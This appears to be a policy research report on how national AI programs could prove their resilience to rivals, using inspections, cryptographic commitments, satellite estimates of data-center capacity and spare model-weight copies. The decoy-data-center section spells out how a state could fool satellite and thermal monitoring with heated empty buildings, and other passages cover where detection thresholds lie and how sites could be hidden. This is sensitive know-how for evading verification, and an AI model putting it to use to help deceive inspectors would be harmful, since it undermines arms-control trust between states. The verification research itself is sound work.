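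Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive international inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore never had convincing evidence that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful arms control agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage alone.

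*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this analysis to monitoring large training runs. An inspector who checks how a developer uses its chips could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Records of outages could reveal how reliable the country's computing is. The rival could store all this and analyze it years later with better AI. Daley's remedy, "filterability", is to design monitoring so that the answer the rival needs can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected. Whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

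Filtering what an inspector sees is harder for a claim of resilience than for a limit on training. An inspector can in principle confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without learning where the bottlenecks are. But a claim of resilience is largely about bottlenecks, so the inspector has to see some of what an attacker wants to know. The defender does have the advantage of mostly needing to show that something exists. The states in Coe and Vaynman's model have to prove an absence, which may require access to the whole country.

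### Does the resilience survive disclosure?

A government can test a claim of resilience before making it by asking whether the program would still be resilient if the rival knew every detail. Suppose the rival from the earlier examples, which attacks only if it expects a delay of more than 12 months, can destroy two sites at once. Suppose also that a program has 12 months of work left on a model and can shift that work freely among ten equal sites. Losing any two would leave it with 80% of its capacity, so the work would take 15 months, a delay of three months. The rival would therefore not attack even if the government published all ten addresses.

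Another program has one main site and a secret spare of the same size. If the rival knew only the main site's address, it would destroy that site, the spare would take over, and the delay might be one month. If it knew both addresses, it would destroy both, and rebuilding might take 20 months, so only the second attack would be worthwhile. The government could truthfully say that its program would recover in a month, but revealing the spare's address to prove it would make the statement false.

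A program can reveal its resilience without making attack easier if that resilience comes from having many sites, but not if it comes from keeping them secret. Having many sites helps only if there are more than a rival can disable, which depends on the type of attack. Ten data centers that run the same control software might survive a missile strike on two of them but all fail in a single cyberattack. A program with many hidden backups could still reveal a few, stop counting on those to be safe, and rely on the rest.

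The test also has to account for what the rival already knows. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so confirming their addresses reveals little. Disclosing what is inside them, or which ones share a power supply, may reveal much more.

### Who does the looking

A government has at least five ways to show a rival that its program is resilient.

| Way of showing | What the rival must take on trust | What the government gives away |
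|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Everything | Whatever it states, to every possible attacker |
| Private briefing | Nearly everything, though it can ask questions | The same details, but only to the rival |
| Visit by an invited expert | The expert's judgment, and the host's choice of what to show | What the expert sees and reports |
| Inspection by a third party | The inspectors' competence and independence | What the inspectors see, and perhaps leak |
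| Inspection by the rival | That the sites it visits are typical | What its own inspectors see, directly to a likely attacker |

Further down the table, the evidence is generally stronger and the exposure greater. The public statement is an exception because it can reveal more than a briefing without being more persuasive. Keeping details out of public view is worthwhile even if the main rival learns them, because terrorists and other hostile states might use them too.

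Inviting outside experts works best when there is little left to hide. France invited observers to see it dismantle the plants that had made its bomb material, and Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, judge that the visits gave sufficient assurance. France lost nothing of military value by showing the plants because they were closing, but an AI program would be showing sites it intended to keep using. Patton and Podvig also point out that invitations do little good if the rival turns them down.

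Iraq's experience shows the weakness of using third-party inspectors as a compromise. A government that suspects them of passing information to its enemy will treat them much as it would treat the enemy. Inspection by the rival avoids any doubt about whom the inspectors work for, and it can be quite narrow. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors checked the coordinates of a supposedly empty missile silo and looked in from a distance to confirm that it held no missile. A comparable inspection of a spare data center might let visitors count the racks of chips and watch a standard test program run on them, without showing them the cables or the developer's own work.

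### Committing to a list and opening part of it

Cryptography can let a state make a complete claim while revealing only part of it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a method, designed for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea feared the declaration would become a target list for a preventive attack if the talks collapsed.

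The method relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code. A government could use the function as follows to prove it had 40 sites.

1. It writes one entry for each site, giving the location and contents, and adds a long random number to each entry.
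2. It computes the code for each entry and publishes the 40 codes, but keeps the entries secret. The published codes are a cryptographic commitment, because the government can no longer change an entry without the change being obvious.
3. The rival picks five of the codes. It can't aim for the most valuable sites, because the codes tell it nothing about them.
4. The government reveals the five entries with their random numbers. The rival computes the codes and checks that they match the published ones.
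5. Inspectors visit the five sites at the same time, so that no equipment can appear twice.

Without the random numbers, a rival with a list of 1,000 suspected locations could compute the code for each and see which ones matched.

Patton and Podvig adapt the method for a government that has no treaty partner. In their example, a country with 300 missile silos promises to keep 200 of them empty and publishes a code for each empty one. Every six months, a random number from a public source, such as the one the University of Chile runs, determines which silo the country opens the next day for commercial satellites to photograph. One day's notice is too short for the country to cheat by removing a missile after the draw. For AI, a day would be too short to fill an empty hall with thousands of working chips, though it might be long enough to copy files to a fake storage site. Inspectors would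 also have to go inside, because a developer can't open a data center for satellites to photograph.

The printed example would need strengthening before use. It shortens each code to eight characters, which allows only about 4.3 billion codes, so the government could quickly compute a false entry that matched one of them and swap sites after the draw. The random numbers have only ten digits, so if the codes were full length, a rival could try every combination of silo and number, about three trillion in all, in under an hour on a modern graphics chip. Full-length codes and much longer random numbers solve both problems.

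Philippe and colleagues go further and combine all the codes into one. They compute a code from each pair of codes, then from each pair of results, until only one remains. To prove that a site was on the list, the government reveals its entry and the few codes that connect it to the final one, six of them for a list of 40. Publishing only the final code also hides the number of sites. The scheme can even cover a whole country. Philippe and colleagues divide a map of North Korea into 151,200 grid points and give each one an entry, nearly all of which would record that there is no site. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, North Korea could then prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about the other points.

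### How much five inspections prove

Suppose that 10 of the 40 listed sites are false, meaning that they don't exist or hold no working equipment. The first pick misses the false sites with probability 30/40. If it does, 29 of the remaining 39 sites are genuine, and so on. The chance that all five picks miss is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36 ≈ 0.22

The rival therefore catches the deception about 78% of the time. It learns where five sites are, and the other 35 stay secret.

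This is just enough evidence to deter the rival in the earlier example, who put the chance that a program was resilient at 40% and would hold back only if it rose above 75%. Suppose a resilient program publishes an honest list and a fragile one adds ten false sites to its list. The fragile program has reason to take this risk, since the rival will attack if it publishes nothing. An honest list always passes five inspections and a padded one passes all five 22% of the time, so five clean inspections raise the rival's estimate to a little over 75%. The expected delay falls to 11.9 months, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. After four clean inspections, the estimate would be 69% and the rival would still attack.

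Five picks are much less likely to catch smaller lies. If four of the 40 sites were false, the rival would find one 43% of the time, and if only one were false, 12.5% of the time. Smaller lies also matter less, because a program with 36 genuine sites is nearly as resilient as one with 40.

The method works much better for long lists than for short ones. The table shows how many sites a rival would have to inspect to get above 75% if a fragile program would falsify a quarter of its list.

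| Sites on the list | False sites | Inspections needed | Share of sites exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 6 | 1.5% |

Coe and Vaynman's two requirements apply here as well. If a program with 40 sites could safely expose ten of them, any number of inspections from five to ten would satisfy both sides. If a program with eight sites could safely expose only two, no number of inspections would satisfy both. Sampling will rarely help with frontier data centers because they are few and large. It is more useful for things a country can have in large numbers, such as stores of backup files or spare parts.

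The two sides would still have to agree on the number of inspections. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. For the list of 40, three inspections would catch the deception 59% of the time, and seven would catch it 89% of the time.

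Repeated inspections add evidence but also reveal more sites. In Patton and Podvig's example, a country that kept missiles in 50 of its 200 supposedly empty silos would have a 25% chance of being caught at each inspection and about a 68% chance over two years. After ten years, the country would have revealed only 20 silos, and it could move its missiles and publish a new list. A developer can't move its data centers, so each inspection permanently reveals a location.

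### What a sampled list cannot prove

Inspectors can confirm that a site holds chips on the day they visit, but not that the developer will leave them there. Even with a perfect inspection record, showing that one site could take over from another requires a trial run with the other site cut off.

The list also can't prove that there are no other sites. Philippe and colleagues would use special inspections of suspicious places to look for undeclared sites. A government proving resilience doesn't need these inspections, but a list that passes every check won't reassure a rival worried about the program's total size.

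Finally, the rival has to agree that a site counts. A hall with chips two generations old might be real spare capacity or a token. The two governments would need to define a site precisely before the first code was published, or they would argue about definitions after every inspection.

Some of the work can begin long before any inspection. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* proposes that nuclear states commit to their inventories now, so that they can prove the history of their warheads if they later agree to verification. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops a system in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments. An AI program could likewise publish a code every month that commits it to a list of its spare sites. If it later revealed some of the old entries, a rival would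 know that the sites had existed for years and that the government had not put them together for show.

### Channels and witnesses in late 2026

Unlike publishing a code, arranging an inspection requires the rival's cooperation. The most obvious place to discuss one is the new AI dialogue between the United States and China. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before the September 2026 summit in Washington. After the summit they announced regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official announcements. Neither mentions inspections, and they differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

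Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the two countries' alert channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Once working, it could carry a private briefing or a commitment code, which is only a line of characters. It could also help a government tell its rival that an outage was an accident. Allowing foreign inspectors into data centers would be a far bigger step than any of these uses.

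Both sides would also have to send the right people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that at the May 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow through, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Talks can also expose a program without any inspection. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity.

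Less official contacts might be a better place to start. In August 2026, Chinese officials and scholars met American participants, including the Asia Society, for a dialogue. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) places it between formal diplomacy and unofficial exchange. Technical experts could use meetings like this to test a commitment scheme on invented sites, without risking real addresses.

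Some AI companies have also begun giving outside evaluators unusual access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

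These evaluators have shown that a company can let outsiders see sensitive work and publish what they find. But they assess the safety of models and of the companies' practices. Checking whether a program could recover from an attack would require different skills, including knowledge of power systems and data center engineering. The companies' right to redact would probably cover the details a rival wanted. China would also have little reason to rely on American organizations that work by agreement with American companies. Daley proposes a technical secretariat that both countries would govern jointly. It would come closer to what a rival could trust, but it does not exist.

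## Dispersed data centers

If a national AI program claims that its data centers are dispersed, a rival can check much of that claim on its own, because large data centers are visible in satellite images. The images show far less about what the buildings contain and whether one could take over another's work.

### Counting sites by capacity

The number of sites is a poor guide to dispersal. Suppose a program has ten data centers, one with 60% of the computing capacity and nine with about 4.4% each. It has ten addresses, but most of its capacity is at one of them. A better measure squares each site's share of capacity, adds the squares and divides one by the total:

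N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀²)

Ten equal sites give 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. The lopsided program gives 1 / (0.6² + 9 × 0.0444²), or about 2.6, so it is roughly as dispersed as two or three equal sites. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

An attacker doesn't choose targets at random, so the share of the largest site matters as well. If a program has W months of work left, loses a fraction f of its capacity and can move the work freely to the rest, the delay before any rebuilding is

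W × f / (1 − f)

With 12 months of work left, losing one of ten equal sites delays completion by 1.3 months, and losing the site with 60% of capacity delays it by 18 months. The rival in the earlier examples, which attacks only if it expects a delay of more than 12 months, would need to disable over half the capacity. These figures assume that the developer can move a training run to several smaller sites. If it can't, the delay is longer.

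Sites also count for less if they can fail together. If the largest site and three of the small ones draw power from the same grid, a grid failure would take out 73% of the capacity, and treating those four sites as one lowers N from 2.6 to 1.8. The right grouping depends on the attack. Sites on separate grids may share a fiber route, and N is 1 for a cyberattack on control software that every site runs. Even distant sites may not be independent. Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in two Gulf countries in the same month.

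A shared chip supplier is a different kind of dependency, because losing it would not stop any site that is already running, but no site could then replace its losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. If N counts chip suppliers, almost every program has an N close to 1.

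The result also depends on what counts as a site. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an open database of large AI data centers, generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site if they have the same chip owner or operator. If two such buildings were nine kilometers apart, one could easily survive a strike on the other, though they would count as a single site.

### How Epoch AI measures a data center from outside

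Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find data centers and estimate their capacity. They usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Permits provide some details the images don't show. American developers normally need an air quality permit because diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit documents often give the number and size of the generators. Some also include blueprints.

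A building's cooling capacity then shows roughly how much power its computers can draw, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water given in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

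To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch has to guess which chips a building holds, based on records of which companies bought which chips and when. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, or 1,740 watts with its share of the other equipment, a building that can supply 100 MW to its computers can power about 57,000 chips. Epoch then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance.

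Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. The model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of Epoch's reference values, but the analysts tuned the model on some of those values, which makes the match weaker evidence of accuracy. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

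These errors affect measures of dispersal less than measures of total capacity. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the shares and N don't change. Even if the errors differ, N changes little. Two sites estimated to be equal give an N of 2, and if one is really 1.4 times as large as the other, N is 1.95.

Epoch's database began with 13 American sites and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. Epoch is still unsure how much capacity it is missing. Its coverage estimate on 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

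Gaps in a rival's knowledge make a program look easier to damage than it is. Suppose a program has 12 months of work left, and a rival knows of five equal sites but not of the small sites that together hold the same capacity as those five. The rival expects that destroying one of the five would remove 20% of the program's capacity and delay it by three months. It would actually remove 10% and delay the program by 1.3 months. A government that wants to deter attack therefore has some reason to help a rival find more of its sites, as long as there are enough of them to survive being found.

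### Pictures against announcements

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch's database compares companies' statements about two data centers with satellite images of the sites.

One was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center, and a satellite image from the previous day was consistent with this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and images from May and June show them still covering the ground. What looks like steel framing was nearing completion only around August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna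 first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the first phase alone.

The other site was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power it. In April 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35. After a public outcry, the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent ones it was allowed by then. A rival state could not normally fly an aircraft over Memphis, but the analyst argues that satellite images would have been good enough to count the turbines.

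The study was partly a reply to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI. In late 2024 they had argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of that computing power, because they don't readily show how many chips a site has, which type they are or how much power they draw. The analyst concedes that satellite images can't show the chips, but argues that they can be used to check construction progress and visible equipment, and to make rough estimates of capacity. The estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

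Both sides are largely right. A claim of dispersal depends on there being several large sites in different places, which pictures can confirm, and on those sites containing chips, which was Heim and Pilz's main doubt. The two cases involve ordinary exaggeration and rule-breaking by companies that weren't trying to deceive a foreign intelligence service. They show that a government can't safely lie about whether a building exists or when it was finished, but they don't test a deliberate attempt to make a finished building look busy.

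### What stays out of sight

A data center's power reveals little about its chips, as two sites in China illustrate. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei has 169 MW of power and that Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates the first site's computing capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents, while its *Huawei Horinger* estimates the second's at 81,000, about two and a half times as many. The difference comes entirely from Epoch's inference that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, and Horinger mostly uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the comparison is wrong if that inference is wrong.

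Outsiders often don't know who uses a data center either, because AI companies rent capacity under contracts whose details are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI now owns, but its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on one of the largest sites in China, says only that the site's chips possibly belong to ByteDance. A rival can't work out how dispersed a developer's computing is without knowing which sites the developer uses.

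Small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on such a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container. The researchers base their 10 MW estimate on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

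Some larger buildings are also difficult to measure. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. A state could also hide a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that satellite images and similar methods would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or well concealed. A hidden site would need power, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation may be possible.

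Records of chip sales limit how many AI chips a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million untraced. They consider it difficult but not impossible to conceal a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips.

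### Could an empty building pass for a spare?

A fragile program might build empty data centers to look dispersed. Epoch's cost model estimates that a complete site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. An empty site therefore costs at most about a third as much as a working one, and probably less, since the owner could leave out anything not visible from outside.

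An empty building would not pass for a working data center for long. Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the whole North zone from its estimate because that zone has far fewer cooling towers, so its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. A decoy needs a full set of cooling equipment, and the equipment has to run. At Horinger, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored ghosts around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving, were signs that buildings were operating. At Zhangbei, analysts saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers in December 2025 and concluded that those chillers were off, because warm air would have melted it.

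Heat is harder to hide or fake by accident. DataCentreNews UK reports that the British company SatVu offers thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, taken by day or night. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SatVu launched its second satellite in March 2026. An unheated decoy would look cold in these images, and a rival could keep collecting them for months.

But the owner could install electric heaters, which turn power into heat just as chips do. Epoch notes that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their power capacity. Running heaters at 70% in a one-gigawatt decoy would use about 6 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost around $370 million at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, or 3% of the cost of the empty site. Power records wouldn't expose the decoy, because heaters can draw a steady load as easily as servers. Thermal images wouldn't show what the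 machines were for either. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes an image from SatVu's first satellite that shows the heat of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, which has no AI chips.

The electricity may be the more serious drawback where power is scarce, because heaters use power that could run real chips. A program with plenty of power and too few chips would lose little. China is closer to this position than the United States. Cottier and Bye describe its energy as abundant, and American export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. A program short of chips also has the best reason to bluff, because a developer that could get the chips would gain more by filling the building with them.

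Epoch's analysts infer the number of chips in a data center from its cooling and from sales records, so they would credit a heated decoy with chips it didn't have. That method is reasonable for tracking companies that want to use their data centers, but a government can't cite Epoch's figures as proof that a spare site is full.

A rival can best check the bluff against the supply of chips. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026 and that Horinger had used about 11% of them by August. The whole stock would fill eight or nine sites of that size. If China had claimed in August that 20 warm sites like Horinger all ran on 910C chips, a rival would have known that at least half did not, without knowing which. Records of servers, cables and other specialized parts could help in the same way, if the rival could get them.

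In the earlier example, the rival holds back only if a resilient program is at least 4.5 times as likely as a fragile one to produce the evidence. If every resilient program can show a warm second site, such sites stop deterring the rival once more than 22% of fragile programs can show one too. That is quite likely if a large site isn't too expensive relative to the danger, because heaters can make it warm without chips. A fragile program could also fill only a fifth of the racks, which would cost about $17 billion per gigawatt, less than half the full price, and give visitors real chips to inspect.

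An empty building may be a real data center that isn't running yet. One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch didn't judge it operational until May 2026. For over a year it would have looked much like a decoy. A rival that sees a cold building can't tell whether it is a decoy or is waiting for a late delivery of chips. A government also can't treat unfinished sites as spare capacity until they are running.

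### American and Chinese capacity compared

Epoch's latest figures cover 99 data centers with a total of 15.7 GW of computing power. The five largest, all in the United States, have 4.4 GW, or 28%. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1,246 MW, about 8% of the total. Epoch's summary doesn't list sizes for the other 94, but none can be larger than the fifth, so N for the whole set must be between about 22 and 45.

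That range overstates American dispersal because it includes sites in other countries and assumes that any company's work could move to any other company's chips. SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft each own one of the top five sites. If the United States had to rely on a single developer, N might be two or three, or even one. To pool chips, the government would have to make competing companies share them, and preferably arrange this before an attack. The sites are also clustered. Epoch covers 15 in Texas, where most of the state is on its own power grid, and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

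China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, much wider than the typical error in power estimates. They put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but Epoch has since listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to 5.5%. Of the Chinese sites they reviewed, Cottier and Bye thought only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch now lists one of them, Bayin Ulanqab, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about a twelfth of Colossus 2.

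Smaller sites don't prove that China's capacity is more dispersed, since its total is also smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% in early 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. If Horinger had 11% of all 910C chips, it had a smaller share of China's total capacity, which includes other chips. That suggests no one site dominates. But several of the big sites are in Inner Mongolia, including Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab, and the one where the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Sites in one region may share power lines and fiber routes.

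Since 2021, China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project has encouraged building data centers inland. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes clusters as far apart as Shaoguan in the south and Gansu province in the northwest. The project disperses computing capacity, but it also makes the data centers easier for foreign analysts to find.

American sites are still easier to study from public sources because many U.S. local governments put permits online and companies advertise their projects to investors. The Federation of American Scientists counts China among the less transparent countries, and Koopmanschap and Barten found 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributed to China without naming an owner. Some details of Chinese sites are public, though. Epoch dated the completion of one Horinger building from a local government announcement and used Huawei's documents to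 learn what kind of servers the campus had.

China's weaker chips also make its capacity easier to detect. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 needs about 0.84. At those rates, a 10 MW site, the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would have about 4,800 H100-equivalents in China and 11,900 in the United States. To hide the same amount of computing, China would need two and a half times as much power and cooling as the United States.

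In both countries, developers are under pressure to build bigger sites. Epoch reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that large sites make it easier to train more capable models. Spreading chips out for safety may therefore make training slower or more complicated, unless distant sites can work together nearly as well as a single site.

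### Claims a rival can confirm alone

Either country could establish without the other's help that its rival has large data centers in many places, estimate how much power each one can use and, after some months of watching, confirm that most are running. It could also check that no known site has a dominant share. A site with an estimated 8% share might have 11% if Epoch's typical error applied to that site alone, which is still far below the half that would have to disappear to cause a 12-month delay in the earlier example. A hidden site might be larger, but the country couldn't plan an attack on it without finding it.

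Supply records put an upper limit on the number of modern chips in a whole country, but they cannot establish that any particular site is full of them. The limit is tighter for China, which relies more on one domestic supplier, than for the United States, where companies buy chips from several designers. Someone would have to go inside a building to confirm what it holds.

A rival would find it even harder to verify that the sites are independent of each other. Satellite images may reveal that two sites share a substation or power line, but not that they share software, staff or contracts. If a developer ran the month-long test described earlier, with its main site cut off, a rival could confirm the shutdown from orbit because the fans would stop and the building would cool. The other sites would look the same as before, whether or not they had taken over the training run.

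## Spare copies of model weights

Spare copies of model weights are the cheapest form of resilience an AI program can have, because weights are a file that a developer can copy to another continent in an afternoon. For the same reason, they are the least useful form to show a rival. A data center, by contrast, costs billions of dollars and is visible in satellite images.

### How long a copy takes

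Suppose a model has two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the developer stores each in one byte. The weights then take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits, and a link that carries 5 gigabits a second can send them to another site in 3,200 seconds, about 53 minutes. A 2 TB model is realistic, since *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which covers a workshop on verifying AI, says the weights of the most powerful models take up multiple terabytes of memory.

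A checkpoint from an unfinished training run is several times larger than the finished weights. Training software usually keeps two running averages for each parameter, which it uses to decide the next adjustment, and it stores the parameter and both averages more precisely, in 2 to 4 bytes each. A checkpoint of the same model is therefore 12 to 24 TB and takes 5 to 11 hours to send over the same link. At the larger size, a developer that saves a checkpoint every six hours would need a link of about 9 gigabits a second to keep a second site up to date, which is modest for a large data center.

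A rival can do this arithmetic too, so it will assume that copies exist. If 99% of resilient programs and 95% of fragile ones keep a copy somewhere else, then by the rule used earlier, perfect proof of a copy would raise the rival's estimate that a program is resilient from 40% to 41%. Almost any program could truthfully claim to have a copy, which makes the claim easy to believe but weak evidence of resilience.

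### What a copy protects

Having the copies still matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 12 months of work left, all of which depends on a finished model that took four months to train, and an attack destroys 40% of its computing capacity. With a copy of the model elsewhere, the remaining 60% needs 20 months to do the work, a delay of eight months. Without one, the developer must first retrain the model, which takes nearly seven months on the remaining chips and brings the delay to almost 15 months. A rival that attacks only when it expects a delay of more than 12 months would therefore attack only if it believed the program had no copy. But since it assumed from the start that the copy existed, it already expected a delay of eight months, and proof would not change that estimate.

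A developer with a surviving copy can keep using a finished model with few chips. Nvidia reports that one machine with eight of its chips served a 400-billion-parameter model at over 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for a single user. Two such machines have enough memory for the two-trillion-parameter model. An attack on data centers is therefore very unlikely to take away a capability a program already has.

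Two machines can't do much research, however. If AI systems are doing a program's research, the pace depends on how many of them the program can run at once, and a spare copy of the weights doesn't replace the chips they ran on. Training the next model also requires those chips, along with knowledge that the weights don't contain. A later RAND report treats "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, as a sensitive asset in their own right. A developer can back up its code and experiment records alongside the weights, but it can't back up what its researchers remember.

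### Proving that a file is in storage

A rival might doubt that spare copies exist if it thought the developer feared theft enough to keep everything in one building. Cryptographers have developed several ways to settle such doubts, mostly for customers who pay a company to store their data and want to check that it has.

The simplest option is the hash commitment described earlier, which would show that a weights file the developer later produced was the original. It wouldn't prove that the developer still has the file, because the published hash is only a few dozen characters long and would survive the file's deletion.

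A proof of retrievability is a way to detect deletion. *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a client stores a file on a server, keeps only a short private fingerprint and sends the server challenges from time to time. In a typical version, the client first adds redundant data so that it could rebuild the file from any 99% of its pieces, then asks for pieces at random. If the server has lost more than 1% of the pieces, a request for 460 of them would reveal the loss 99% of the time. With 4-kilobyte pieces, the client can check a 2 TB file by downloading less than 2 megabytes.

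Under the formal definition, anyone with access to a server that passes these audits must be able to rebuild the whole file from its answers. A customer wants this, but a developer can't let a rival do it. The developer would have to encrypt the weights first, so the rival would be auditing 2 TB of what looks like random data. The rival would learn that the developer could retrieve the data, but not what the data was, where it was or whether there was more than one copy.

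Proofs of replication show that a company is storing several copies of the data. According to *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020), some schemes use slow encodings and timed audits, and the Filecoin storage network uses this kind of check. The company scrambles each copy differently with a deliberately slow procedure. If scrambling takes an hour and the auditor demands random pieces of every copy within ten seconds, a company that kept only one copy could not produce the others in time.

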